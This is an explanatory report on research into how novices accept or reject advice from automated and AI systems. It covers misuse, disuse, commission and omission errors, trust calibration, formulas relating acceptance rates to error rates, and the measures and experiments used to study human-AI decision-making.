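# How novices' acceptance of AI advice relates to errors in supervisory tasks

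## What it means to supervise a machine that gives advice

Human factors, the study of how people work with technical systems, has long examined how people respond to a machine's advice. The machine proposes something, such as a route, a diagnosis or a vehicle to send, and a person accepts or rejects it. Either choice may be wrong. People with no professional training in the task now make many of these decisions. Researchers count how often these people accept the advice and how often they err, and those who accept it often can make few errors or many.

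An experiment at the University of Western Australia used a simple version of the task of supervising a machine that gives advice. An undergraduate views a map, a search area and two uninhabited vehicles, which may fly, drive or sail. One vehicle is the better choice for the mission. A program called the Recommender labels the vehicle it favours Plan A and the other Plan B, and the student picks one. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for 73 students, who each completed 150 missions. After every mission, the students learned whether the Recommender's choice and their own were correct.

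A student could in principle find the answer alone. Each vehicle has a score for travel time, for how easily third parties would discover it and for fuel consumption, and lower is better on all three. Percentages on the screen give the weight of each score, and symbols along a vehicle's path mark conditions, such as rain, that raise or lower a score. The student need only compare the vehicles on one score when the weights are 80, 10 and 10 percent, but has more to work out when they are 40, 40 and 20. The Recommender does the same calculation and sometimes gets it wrong because it leaves out a condition or uses the wrong size for its effect. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) describes a version of the task in which a condition might add 14 minutes to a vehicle's journey while the Recommender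 adds only 10.

Choosing the vehicle is a supervisory task because the machine does much of the work, and a person watches it or checks its proposals and can step in. In a talk summarised in a National Academies volume, the engineering professor Cummings described such tasks more broadly, as any situation in which a person tries to carry out a task and a computer mediates the process at some point. The student is a novice, meaning a person without professional training in the task, though novices in these experiments do get some instruction. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), which used the same vehicle task, undergraduates watched a 20-minute presentation and completed 20 missions by hand before receiving any advice.

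Reliability is the share of the machine's advice that is correct, and the acceptance rate is the share of all its recommendations, right or wrong, that the person follows. Tatasciore and colleagues set reliability at 80 percent, so the Recommender favoured the right vehicle on 120 of the 150 missions and the wrong one on 30. They told the students that the system was highly reliable but not perfect.

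Reliability figures from different papers do not always measure the same thing. Gegoff and colleagues counted the Recommender as unreliable on any mission where it displayed inaccurate information, even if it named the right vehicle. Their "65 percent reliable" machine could therefore give good advice on more than 65 percent of missions. Tatasciore and colleagues counted missions as reliable when the Recommender made an error too small to change its advice.

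### The four outcomes of a piece of advice

Advice is correct or wrong, and the person accepts or rejects it, which leaves four possibilities.

| | The student accepts (Plan A) | The student rejects (Plan B) |
|---|---|---|
| The advice is correct | Correct acceptance | Disuse |
| The advice is wrong | Misuse | Correct rejection |

Misuse, or over-reliance, is accepting wrong advice, and disuse, or under-reliance, is rejecting correct advice. Many papers call a correct acceptance a "hit", a term from signal detection theory, which is a mathematical account of decisions under uncertainty, but the definition of a hit also varies. Gegoff and colleagues counted a hit only if the student correctly chose Plan A and correctly judged whether the Recommender's information was accurate, to separate informed agreement from lucky agreement.

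In a laboratory task with two vehicles to choose from, anyone who rejects a wrong recommendation ends up with the right vehicle. Decisions outside the laboratory often involve more than two options, so rejecting a wrong recommendation does not guarantee a correct decision. A doctor who rightly rejects a suggested diagnosis still has to find the correct one, and may fail.

The acceptance rate is based on the total of the table's left-hand column, so it doesn't distinguish between accepting correct plans and accepting wrong ones. If 120 of 150 plans are correct, a student who accepts only those 120 has an acceptance rate of 80 percent and makes no errors. A student who accepts 90 correct plans and all 30 wrong ones has the same rate but makes 60 errors, because 30 correct plans were also rejected.

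### Commission errors and omission errors

The vehicle task always shows a recommendation on the screen. Many other machines give advice only when they detect something, and a second pair of terms is useful for these. In *Automation*, a final report on research for NASA's Ames Research Center, Skitka distinguished two errors that automated aids can lead people to make. A person makes a commission error by following an automated directive without verifying it, or despite other information that contradicts it. An omission error is a failure to notice a problem because the aid didn't detect it.

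In one of Skitka's experiments, undergraduates flew a simplified aircraft on a computer. They kept a marker on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a point on a map, and pressed another button if a gauge moved into its red zone. Half the students also had a monitoring aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Out of 100 events, the aid gave no prompt for six and a wrong directive for six others. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and the map could not.

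If the aid tells a student to respond to a gauge that is plainly in its normal range and the student presses the button, the student has made a commission error. This is also misuse as defined in the table, because the student accepted wrong advice. If a gauge moves into the red, no prompt appears, and the student keeps steering, the student has made an omission error without accepting any advice, because the aid gave none. The acceptance rate therefore excludes this error, and a researcher who recorded only responses to advice would miss it.

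The student has treated the absence of a prompt as a sign that all is well. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) describes this using Meyer's distinction between "compliance", which is acting on a warning, and "reliance", which is taking no action because no warning has come. In these terms, undue compliance leads to commission errors and undue reliance leads to omission errors. (Most authors use "reliance" for both.) One could also treat silence as a standing recommendation to do nothing, which would turn every omission error into misuse. But it would then be hard to count the recommendations a person has accepted, because silence has no natural unit and the count would depend on how finely one divides the time.

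Trained crews also make omission errors. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes how the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene.

People overlook gauges even when they have no computer aid, so a missed problem doesn't prove that the aid caused the miss. For this reason, Skitka gave the other half of the students the same events without an aid; only the difference between the groups is attributable to automation. People with an aid can also miss problems for reasons other than deferring to it. Alberdi and colleagues studied software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms, the X-ray images that radiologists read for signs of breast cancer. If the software marks too many harmless areas, radiologists may spend so long dismissing them that they search the rest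 of the image less thoroughly and miss a cancer.

Complacency is the term most often associated with omission errors, but it has no agreed definition. Under the most workable one, a person is complacent if they check a machine less often than its error rate and the consequences of a miss would justify. Without such a standard, calling someone complacent is little more than a criticism. Gegoff and colleagues cite theorists who consider it adaptive to check a machine less if it has rarely failed, and a person who does so will occasionally miss something without having been careless. Alberdi and colleagues report Moray's objection that talk of complacency blames operators for problems that often lie in the design of the tool.

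### Trust and reliance

Lee and See distinguish trust from reliance, which people mix up in everyday speech. They define trust as an attitude in which a person expects the machine to help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable to it. Reliance is a behaviour, such as choosing Plan A or leaving an autopilot switched on. They connect the two with a sequence taken from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow.

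Circumstances often prevent operators from using a machine they trust and intend to use. They may have no time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. People may also rely on a machine without trusting it much. Wickens and Dixon, as Alberdi and colleagues report, suggested that people with a heavy workload knowingly depend on an imperfect aid to keep their attention for other things. People's skill at doing the task by hand and the risk attached to the decision also affect how far they rely on a machine.

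The main rival to the definition of trust as an attitude comes from Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, who in 1995 defined it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, which is closer to an intention. *Trust Us* compares the two definitions and connects them with a simple model: a person weighs trust as an attitude against the perceived risk, and the result is trust as an intention. For this report, the difference between the definitions matters less than the gap between either kind of trust and what people do. A questionnaire measures an attitude and a log of button presses measures behaviour, and a change in one is weak evidence of a change in the other.

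In 1987, Muir gave the usual answer to how much a supervisor should trust a machine: the supervisor "must learn to calibrate his trust" (quoted in Cancro, Pan and Foulds, 2022, *Tell Me Something That Will Help Me Trust You*). This means trusting the machine as much as its trustworthiness warrants and using it accordingly. Lee and See drew this as a graph of the person's trust against the machine's capability, with calibrated trust on the diagonal. Above the line is overtrust, which may lead to misuse, and below it is distrust, which may lead to disuse.

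Lee and See added that a person's trust can be right on average but still too coarse. Trust has poor resolution if large differences in capability produce only small differences in trust. It has low specificity if it applies to the machine as a whole and does not change with the function in use or from moment to moment. A student might believe, correctly, that the Recommender is right four times in five. That belief is on the diagonal, but it does not help the student pick out the 30 bad plans. Cancro and colleagues make the same point about a machine with 99 percent accuracy, since a user who knows that figure still cannot tell whether the case at hand is the one in a hundred. Fully calibrated trust therefore changes with the machine's reliability both overall and case by case.

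*The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019), a paper on highly automated driving, describes calibrated trust as a condition with neither misuse nor disuse. This is a reasonable ideal but a poor test of whether a particular person has trusted sensibly. A student who knows the Recommender's reliability but cannot spot its mistakes does best to accept every plan, and will commit 30 acts of misuse by doing so.

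### Where the terms come from

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) raised this worry before the vocabulary existed, arguing that automating an industrial process may expand the problems with its human operator instead of eliminating them. Designers who try to remove the operator still leave that person the tasks they could not automate, often without adequate support. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates another of Bainbridge's points, that a company installs an automatic system because it does the job more reliably or more cheaply than the operator, and then asks the operator to monitor whether it is working.

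That arrangement has now spread to office work. *AI and the ironies of automation*, a commentator's essay, applies Bainbridge's observations to AI agents, programs that carry out a job while a person monitors them and may step in if something goes wrong. The operators Bainbridge had in mind knew their plant, but a person overseeing an AI agent may have no training in its work and may be worse at it than the agent.

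In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished four terms, starting with "use", which meant operators voluntarily turning automation on or off. "Misuse" was overreliance, which can result in failures of monitoring or biased decisions. "Disuse" was neglect or underuse, which they attributed mainly to false alarms. "Abuse" was the automation of functions by designers and managers without due regard for the effect on human performance. Misuse and disuse have since taken on narrower meanings. Parasuraman and Riley used them for patterns in how people treat a system, but in the vehicle experiments a single accepted or rejected plan is enough. The narrower sense loses some of the original meaning, including the omission errors that "failures of monitoring" would cover, but it at least allows researchers to count instances.

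Mosier and colleagues introduced the phrase "automation bias" in 1996 in a study of pilots in a simulated flight, and Skitka, Mosier and others then studied it in students. Tatasciore and colleagues quote a definition that describes people using an aid's output as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". This means that people rely on the machine's answer instead of finding and weighing the information themselves.

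The term for the opposite tendency, "algorithm aversion", came almost twenty years later from another field, forecasting. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) used it for the preference for a human forecaster over a statistical algorithm that predicts more accurately. They were particularly interested in people who had seen the algorithm make mistakes. Later authors broadened the term. Cancro and colleagues apply it to any supervisor who immediately overrides a machine's recommendation, and they place the ideal partnership somewhere between that extreme and automation bias.

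The picture of two extremes with a happy medium between them can mislead, because moving from one towards the other changes only a person's leaning, the general tendency to accept or reject advice whatever its quality. (Signal detection theory calls this "bias", which is easily confused with "automation bias".) A student who leans further towards Plan A will accept more of the correct plans but also more of the wrong ones, so disuse falls and misuse rises. To reduce both at once, the student needs better discrimination, the ability to tell right advice from wrong in each case.

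## How acceptance rates turn into error rates

For a task with two options, a short formula shows how leaning and discrimination affect a supervisor's error rate. Let q be the machine's reliability, h the share of its correct advice that the supervisor accepts, and m the share of its wrong advice that the supervisor accepts. Leaning raises or lowers h and m together, and discrimination determines the gap between them.

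The acceptance rate, A, is the correct advice accepted plus the wrong advice accepted:

A = qh + (1 − q)m

The error rate, E, is the correct advice rejected (disuse) plus the wrong advice accepted (misuse):

E = q(1 − h) + (1 − q)m

The first equation gives qh = A − (1 − q)m, and putting this into the second gives

E = q − A + 2(1 − q)m

If m stays fixed, each extra point of acceptance removes a point of error, because all the extra acceptances are of correct advice. Eliminating m instead of h gives E = q + A − 2qh. If h stays fixed, all the extra acceptances are of wrong advice, so each point adds a point of error. Someone who knows only the reliability and the acceptance rate cannot tell whether extra acceptances are reducing error or adding to it.

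In the vehicle task, q is 0.8. The table shows five ways in which a student might respond to the 150 recommendations.

| What the student does | h | m | Acceptance rate | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects only the wrong plans | 100% | 0% | 80% | 0% |
| Accepts 80% of plans regardless of quality | 80% | 80% | 80% | 32% |
| Accepts every wrong plan and rejects 30 correct ones | 75% | 100% | 80% | 40% |
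| Accepts everything | 100% | 100% | 100% | 20% |
| Catches 18 wrong plans but also rejects 18 correct ones | 85% | 40% | 76% | 20% |

The formula also shows why a student who cannot tell good plans from bad does best to accept them all. For this student, h and m both equal A, so E = q − (2q − 1)A. With q at 0.8, each ten-point rise in acceptance lowers the error rate by six points. Accepting only 80% of plans, to match the machine's reliability, would make the student's error rate 12 points higher than accepting all of them.

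### When one more acceptance helps

Suppose on a given mission the advice is right with probability p and the person's own answer is right with probability r. Accepting the advice lowers the expected number of errors if p is greater than r. The ideal decision-maker in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) follows essentially this rule, choosing whichever source has the higher expected payoff given everything known about the case.

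With two options, rejecting the advice means choosing the other one, so r equals 1 − p. The student should therefore accept whenever the advice is more likely right than wrong. A student who knows only that the Recommender is 80 percent reliable starts with p at 0.8. A vague suspicion might lower p to 0.6, but the student should still accept the plan.

Over a whole session, a person who sometimes rejects advice makes fewer errors than one who accepts everything only if most of the rejected advice was wrong. In symbols, (1 − q)(1 − m) must exceed q(1 − h). The person must therefore be more than q/(1 − q) times as likely to reject a wrong recommendation as a correct one. This threshold is four times when the machine is 80 percent reliable, nine times at 90 percent and 99 times at 99 percent. The last student in the table rejects 60 percent of the wrong plans and 15 percent of the correct ones,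 a ratio of exactly four, and so makes 30 errors, the same number as someone who accepts every plan without checking the map.

### More options and unequal costs

When a task has more than two options, let c be the share of rejected wrong recommendations after which the person finds the right answer. The error rate then gains a third term:

E = q(1 − h) + (1 − q)m + (1 − q)(1 − m)(1 − c)

In a task with four options and an 80 percent reliable machine, a person who recognises every piece of wrong advice but has to guess among the other three options still errs 13 percent of the time. The rule of comparing p with r still holds, but r is no longer 1 − p, so it can make sense to accept advice that is probably wrong. For example, if the advice has a 40 percent chance of being right and the person's own best answer has a 30 percent chance, accepting the advice is the better choice.

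People who reject wrong AI advice may still answer incorrectly. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports an experiment that included 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence. The model was wrong on 76 of them. With one form of assistance, participants adopted the model's suggestion 77 percent of the time when it was right and 61 percent when it was wrong. Those who rejected a wrong suggestion answered correctly in only 28.9 percent of cases.

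The formulas so far count every error equally. Suppose instead that accepting a wrong plan does M units of harm and rejecting a correct one does D. In a two-option task, the person should then accept only if p is greater than M/(M + D). If accepting a wrong plan is nine times as harmful, the threshold is 0.9, and a student who cannot judge individual plans should reject every recommendation from the 80 percent reliable machine. If each wrongly rejected plan does one unit of harm, rejecting everything would produce four times as many errors as accepting everything (120 rather than 30) but less total harm (120 units rather than 270).

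### The range of outcomes at each acceptance rate

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, worked out which levels of accuracy are possible at each acceptance rate, which they call "adherence", in tasks with two options. In terms of errors, the lowest possible rate is the distance between A and q. The highest is 1 minus the distance between A and 1 − q. For a machine with 80 percent reliability:

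| Acceptance rate | Fewest errors possible | Errors with no discrimination | Most errors possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| 60% | 20% | 44% | 60% |
| 80% | 0% | 32% | 40% |
| 90% | 10% | 26% | 30% |
| 100% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

A person who accepts less than a fraction 2q − 1 of the recommendations, which is 60 percent here, is certain to make more errors than the machine would alone, because even if they reject every wrong recommendation, they must also reject a larger number of correct ones. For a machine with 90 percent reliability, the threshold is 80 percent. There is no equivalent upper threshold, so someone who accepts 95 percent of the advice from the 80 percent reliable machine can still make fewer errors than it does, if most of the recommendations they reject are wrong.

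An acceptance rate is therefore most informative about errors when it is very low or very high, and least informative in the middle. Accuracy alone is also ambiguous. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine a machine that is right 70 percent of the time and people who accept half its advice but cannot judge it, so they are right half the time. Two new designs each raise their accuracy to 60 percent. With one, people accept only 30 percent of the advice, all of it correct. With the other, they accept 90 percent, and every rejection is a mistake. A researcher who compared only accuracy would call the designs equally good. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) likewise warns that a team's accuracy cannot show whether people got better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice or just adopted correct advice more often.

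To separate these cases, Schoeffer and colleagues propose a score, Q, which runs from 0 for the worst accuracy possible at a given acceptance rate to 1 for the best. A score of 0.5 does not generally represent chance. People whose acceptance rate is above the machine's reliability, q, and who cannot tell correct advice from incorrect have an expected score of 1 − q, so chance performance scores lower when the machine is more reliable. Comparing h with m directly avoids this problem.

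In their reanalysis of an experiment by Liu, Lai and Tan, for example, the AI was right about 67 percent of the time, and participants who saw its static explanations accepted 86 percent of its advice. They accepted about 85 percent of the correct advice and 87 percent of the wrong advice, so they did not usefully distinguish the two. They rejected correct advice in 10.0 percent of all decisions and wrong advice in only 4.1 percent, which made their accuracy about six points lower than the AI's alone.

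People can also beat a machine by luck. If seven out of ten recommendations are correct and a person accepts seven of the ten at random, the person has an 18 percent chance of getting more right answers than the machine. Even over 100 decisions, a person who randomly accepts 95 percent of the advice from a 60 percent reliable machine has about a 31 percent chance of beating it.

### Wrong overall reliance and poor discrimination

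An acceptance rate includes many cases in which the person would have chosen the same option without help. For example, a student who never looks at the Recommender's labels might get 85 percent of the missions right alone. If the student's mistakes are unrelated to the machine's, the two will agree on 71 percent of missions, and the acceptance rate will be 71 percent even though the advice had no influence. Guo and colleagues therefore measure reliance only where the person's own answer differs from the machine's. This requires the person to answer before seeing the advice, which doesn't happen in many experiments and most workplaces.

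Earlier studies gave seemingly contradictory evidence about whether people rely on AI too little or too much. Teams of people and AI often did better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests too little reliance. But most individual errors came from accepting wrong advice, which suggests too much. Both can be true of people who reject some correct advice and accept some wrong advice.

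Guo and colleagues separate the two problems by comparing four scores. The baseline is the score from always following either the person's first answers or the machine's, whichever scores higher. The benchmark is the score of an ideal decision-maker who chooses between them case by case, using all the available information. The third is the score of an ideal decision-maker who must side with the machine as often as the real person did, but can choose the best cases for it. The fourth is the real person's score.

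Suppose these scores are 80, 90, 88 and 82 percent. Combining the two sources could add at most ten percentage points, from 80 to 90. The person lost two of those points by siding with the machine too often or too seldom (the reliance loss) and six by siding with it in the wrong cases (the discrimination loss). The person gained the remaining two.

The authors applied this method to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which online participants answered law school admission questions with AI advice. The participants did better than either people or the AI alone, but achieved only a small part of the possible gain. They relied on the AI more than was ideal, but this lowered their performance only slightly. Almost all the loss came from poor discrimination. In an experiment by Lai and Tan on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal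 decision-maker could gain little from their judgments. In such an experiment, people with AI advice are unlikely to outperform the AI alone, however well they use the advice.

The method has two weaknesses. First, the main analysis estimates the ideal from the experiment's own data, so when no two cases look alike, the ideal decision-maker in effect knows how each one turned out. This exaggerates what a real person could have achieved, although Guo and colleagues reached the same conclusions with a more cautious estimate. Second, the split between reliance loss and discrimination loss can mislead when someone always accepts the AI's advice. The constrained ideal must then always accept it too, so the discrimination loss is zero and the whole shortfall counts as reliance loss. But the person may be accepting everything because they cannot tell good advice from bad, in which case accepting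 everything is the best policy available to them.

People can also err by accepting too little advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten datasets, with participants ranging from non-experts to dermatologists, in which the AI was right 77 percent of the time. In 21 percent of all cases, people disagreed with an AI that was right, and they adopted its answer in only 34 percent of these. In another 13 percent, they disagreed with an AI that was wrong, and they kept their own correct answer in 80 percent of these. By these figures, people resolved the disagreements wrongly in about 16.5 percent of all cases, whereas always siding with the AI would have been wrong in 13 percent. Berger and colleagues concluded that people relied on the advice too little and were also poor at telling right advice from wrong.

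### People and AI against the better of the two

The largest body of evidence on whether a person improves on a machine comes from meta-analyses. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. They compared performance using Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two average scores in standard deviations.

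On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The second figure was −0.27 for tasks in which people chose from a fixed set of options, which includes most advice-taking. Results varied widely between experiments. When people alone outperformed the AI alone, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54).

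An experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, which Vaccaro and colleagues describe, shows both patterns with AI of the same accuracy:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. The arithmetic supports this. To improve on accepting everything in the review task, participants needed to be about 2.7 times as likely to reject wrong advice as correct advice, and people who are right 55 percent of the time have little basis for telling the two apart that well. But the meta-analysis pooled performance scores, not acceptance rates, so it cannot show whether the losses came from too much acceptance, too little, or acceptance in the wrong cases.

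There are other reasons not to treat −0.23 as universal. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the loss was no longer clear when the analysis covered only studies from 2022 and 2023. The experiments also gave people little chance to learn. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that only ten had told participants the correct answers as they went along. Results tended to be better in those ten, but the evidence was tentative and no study had varied feedback experimentally. An average that weights all errors equally may also miss the reason for having a supervisor. Vaccaro and colleagues note that in radiology or bail decisions it may be worth keeping a person who lowers overall accuracy but prevents rare and very serious mistakes.

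Most of the pooled studies used traditional AI that classifies or predicts, and few used generative AI. A later meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covers only generative AI. They had AI agents find and read the studies, and pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers, with almost no overlap with the earlier set. Again, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). The second figure is less certain because it rests on 171 results, from the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, and it shrank to −0.20 without the outlying experiments. Online crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants did.

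More capable AI will not necessarily close this gap. As the AI becomes more reliable, a person must be much more selective about which recommendations to reject for the rejections to help. Someone who rejects one in ten recommendations from a 95 percent reliable AI can at best match its accuracy.

The formula assumes that the AI gives one fixed answer, which the person accepts or rejects. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) compared that arrangement with conversation. With one-way advice, again using data from Bansal and colleagues, people achieved only 21 to 38 percent of the gain that perfect selection would have allowed, and they did worse than unaided people on every question that the AI got wrong. Other participants, who could discuss questions with GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B, improved even on questions that the model could not solve alone. Both models are now well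 behind the best available, but the result shows a limit of the formula, because in a conversation the person can change the advice before deciding whether to accept it.

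## How experiments measure acceptance and calibrated trust

An experimenter who knows the right answers can calculate the share of correct advice that a person accepts (h) and the share of wrong advice that they accept (m). But not every acceptance is due to the advice, and some experimental designs are better than others at showing which ones are.

### Four ways to present the advice

In an answer-first experiment, the participant studies a case and gives an answer, sees the machine's advice, and then gives a final answer. Psychologists used this procedure, which they called the "judge-advisor system", to study advice between people before AI researchers adopted it. A switch to the machine's answer is good evidence that the advice had an effect, because the experimenter knows the participant's first answer.

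Experiments that make participants answer before they see the advice may find less acceptance than there would be in a workplace where the advice arrives with the case. Committing to an answer first, which few workplaces require, makes people think the case through and may also make them reluctant to change their minds.

Other experiments, including the vehicle task, show the advice from the start. This is closer to ordinary work, but the experimenter cannot see what the participant would have answered unaided and has to estimate it from other trials or other people. Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, in *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task*, made this estimate possible by switching the AI off at intervals. Their 132 online participants sorted 256 distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as bear, clock and oven. Participants saw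 the AI's suggestions for 48 images in a row, then worked without them for the next 16, and repeated this cycle four times. Everyone saw the same images in a random order, so the researchers had answers to each image from people with advice and from people without it.

Participants were more accurate with the AI than without it, even when they used the weakest of three AI models, which was less accurate than they were. Their accuracy with the AI came close to a theoretical maximum, the share of images that either the person or the AI would classify correctly. Because nobody classified the same image both with and without advice, the comparison shows how the advice affected the group but not whether a particular person changed an answer.

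In a third design, participants see the case and decide whether to ask for the machine's advice, which sometimes takes extra time or money. Researchers measure how much people want the advice by counting requests, and some have participants bid for it. But people are likely to ask about the cases they find hard, so the advice they see is not a fair sample of all the advice available. The acceptance rate also depends on whether the researcher divides by the number of requests or the number of cases. Someone who asks for advice on 40 of 100 cases and follows it on 36 has accepted 90 percent of the advice they saw but used it on only 36 percent of the cases.

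Participants delegate by handing a case to the machine without seeing its answer, or by switching on an automatic mode and letting it run. This is close to what Parasuraman and Riley called "use". Delegation shows how people compare the machine's ability with their own, overall or for a certain kind of case, but not whether they would recognise a wrong recommendation, because they have none to inspect. People may also keep a task because they enjoy it or want to stay in control, even if they think the machine would do it better.

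### One set of decisions, seven measures

An invented example shows how much the choice of measure matters. A person answers 100 two-option questions. After each answer, the person sees the AI's advice and may switch answers.

| Before the person sees the advice | Questions | What the person does next | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person and AI are both right | 48 | Keeps the answer | 48 |
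| Person and AI are both wrong | 8 | Keeps the answer | 0 |
| Only the AI is right | 32 | Switches on 24 | 24 |
| Only the person is right | 12 | Switches on 6 | 6 |

Alone, the person would get 60 questions right and the AI 80. Common measures describe the person's use of the advice as follows.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Final agreement | (48 + 8 + 24 + 6) / 100 | 86% |
| Switch fraction | (24 + 6) / (32 + 12) | 68% |
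| Switching to right advice when first wrong | 24 / 32 | 75% |
| Keeping a right answer against wrong advice | 6 / 12 | 50% |
| Sensitivity, d′ | z(72/80) − z(14/20) | 0.76 |
| Leaning, c | −½ [z(72/80) + z(14/20)] | −0.90 |
| Final accuracy | (48 + 24 + 6) / 100 | 78% |

Final agreement, the acceptance rate defined earlier, is the share of final answers that match the advice. In 56 of the 86 matches here, the person had already given the matching answer before seeing any advice.

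The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the participant switches to the AI's answer. It excludes cases where the participant already agreed with the AI, but it doesn't distinguish switches to right answers from switches to wrong ones.

For tasks in which people estimate a number, researchers often use the weight of advice:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

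If a person first estimates 40, receives the advice 60 and settles on 55, the weight is 15/20, or 0.75. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. The weight is undefined if the advice equals the first estimate, because the formula would divide by zero. In a task with two options, each disagreement has a weight of either 0 or 1, and the average of these weights is the switch fraction. Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) object in *Should I Follow AI-based Advice?* that this measure captures how much advice people take, not whether the advice was good.

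They proposed two rates instead. "Relative AI reliance" is how often people switch to the AI's advice when they were first wrong and the AI was right. "Relative self-reliance" is how often people keep their answer when they were first right and the AI was wrong. Both rates leave out the cases in which the person and the AI agree from the start, because it is impossible to tell whether the person then relied on the AI or on their own judgment. In the example, this removes 56 of the 100 questions, including the eight on which the AI confirmed a mistake. Such a confirmation could stop a supervisor from reconsidering a wrong answer, and neither rate would capture that effect.

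The two rates need to be read together. Someone who switches at random on 90 percent of disagreements will score about 90 percent on the first rate and 10 percent on the second. The two rates will add up to about 100 percent for anyone who switches at random, however often they switch, so only a sum above 100 is a sign that a person is telling good advice from bad. The person in the example has a sum of 125.

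Sensitivity and leaning come from signal detection theory and use h and m. The person ends up agreeing with 72 of the 80 correct recommendations and 14 of the 20 wrong ones, so h is 90 percent and m is 70 percent. The function z converts a share into a position on a normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle: 50 percent becomes 0, and 84 percent becomes about 1. The general formulas are

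d′ = z(h) − z(m)

c = −½ [z(h) + z(m)]

A d′ of 0 means that the person accepts correct and wrong advice equally often, and a higher value means better discrimination. A negative c means that the person leans towards accepting advice. The formulas assume that people's impressions of correct and of wrong advice both follow normal curves with the same spread. If a person accepts all or none of the advice of either kind, z is infinite, so researchers have to adjust the data slightly before using the formulas.

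Part of the person's sensitivity comes from knowing some of the answers rather than from judging the advice. Someone who gave the same first answers but never looked at the AI's advice would agree with 48 of the 80 correct recommendations and 8 of the 20 wrong ones, which gives a d′ of 0.51.

Final accuracy matters most in practice if all errors are equally serious. The person scored 78 percent, while someone who accepted all the advice would have scored 80 percent. The person rejected the advice on 14 questions, and the advice was right on eight of them. Someone who always chose correctly between the person's own answer and the advice would have scored 92 percent.

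### An experiment with hotel reviews

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, applied the two rates to an experiment with 200 online participants, one of whom they later excluded. Each participant judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. For each review, they gave an answer, stated how confident they were, saw the AI's verdict and could then change their answer. About half saw only the verdict. The others also saw highlighting on the words that had influenced the AI most. Everyone received feedback on two practice reviews, but none after that.

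The AI was a fairly simple text classifier with an accuracy of 86 percent. The researchers chose eight reviews that it classified correctly and eight that it misclassified, so every participant received plenty of wrong advice.

| | Verdict only | Verdict and highlighting |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to right advice when first wrong | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Kept a right answer against wrong advice | 71.9% | 69.5% |
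| Accuracy before advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy after advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |
| Trust in the AI, from 1 to 7 | 4.45 | 4.40 |

In the study by Schemmer and colleagues, participants who saw only the verdict switched answers on 28.1 percent of the occasions when the advice would have made a right answer wrong, and on 29.6 percent of those when it would have corrected a mistake. The quality of the advice made almost no difference, which suggests that these participants were reluctant to switch at all, rather than good at recognising wrong advice. Schemmer and colleagues credited them with recognising it because they kept their right answers 72 percent of the time when the advice was wrong, but a strong leaning towards one's own answer is enough to produce a high score for self-reliance.

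Participants who saw the highlighting switched to the advice 38.9 percent of the time when it was right and 30.6 percent when it was wrong, so they could somewhat tell good advice from bad. The rise in switching to right advice was borderline significant (p = 0.05), and the small fall in keeping right answers could easily be chance (p = 0.54). After the advice, accuracy rose by 2.5 percentage points in this group and fell by 1.6 in the other, and this difference is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.02).

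Whether this reliance is appropriate depends on the definition. Schemmer and colleagues' 2022 paper required both rates to be above chance, which it put at 50 percent. In the 2023 paper, reliance is appropriate only if people and the AI together are more accurate than either alone. Neither group met the 2023 standard, because advice did not significantly change their accuracy. The person in the 100-question example, with rates of 75 and 50 percent, is borderline under the 2022 definition and fails the 2023 one.

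### Measuring trust and its calibration

In the hotel experiment, the two groups gave almost the same trust ratings but used the advice differently. To find out whether trust is calibrated, researchers can ask people how much they trust the advice or infer it from their behaviour. According to the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), many studies concerned with performance define or measure trust as reliance or compliance. Participants then don't have to fill in a questionnaire, but researchers can't see any difference between their trust and their behaviour.

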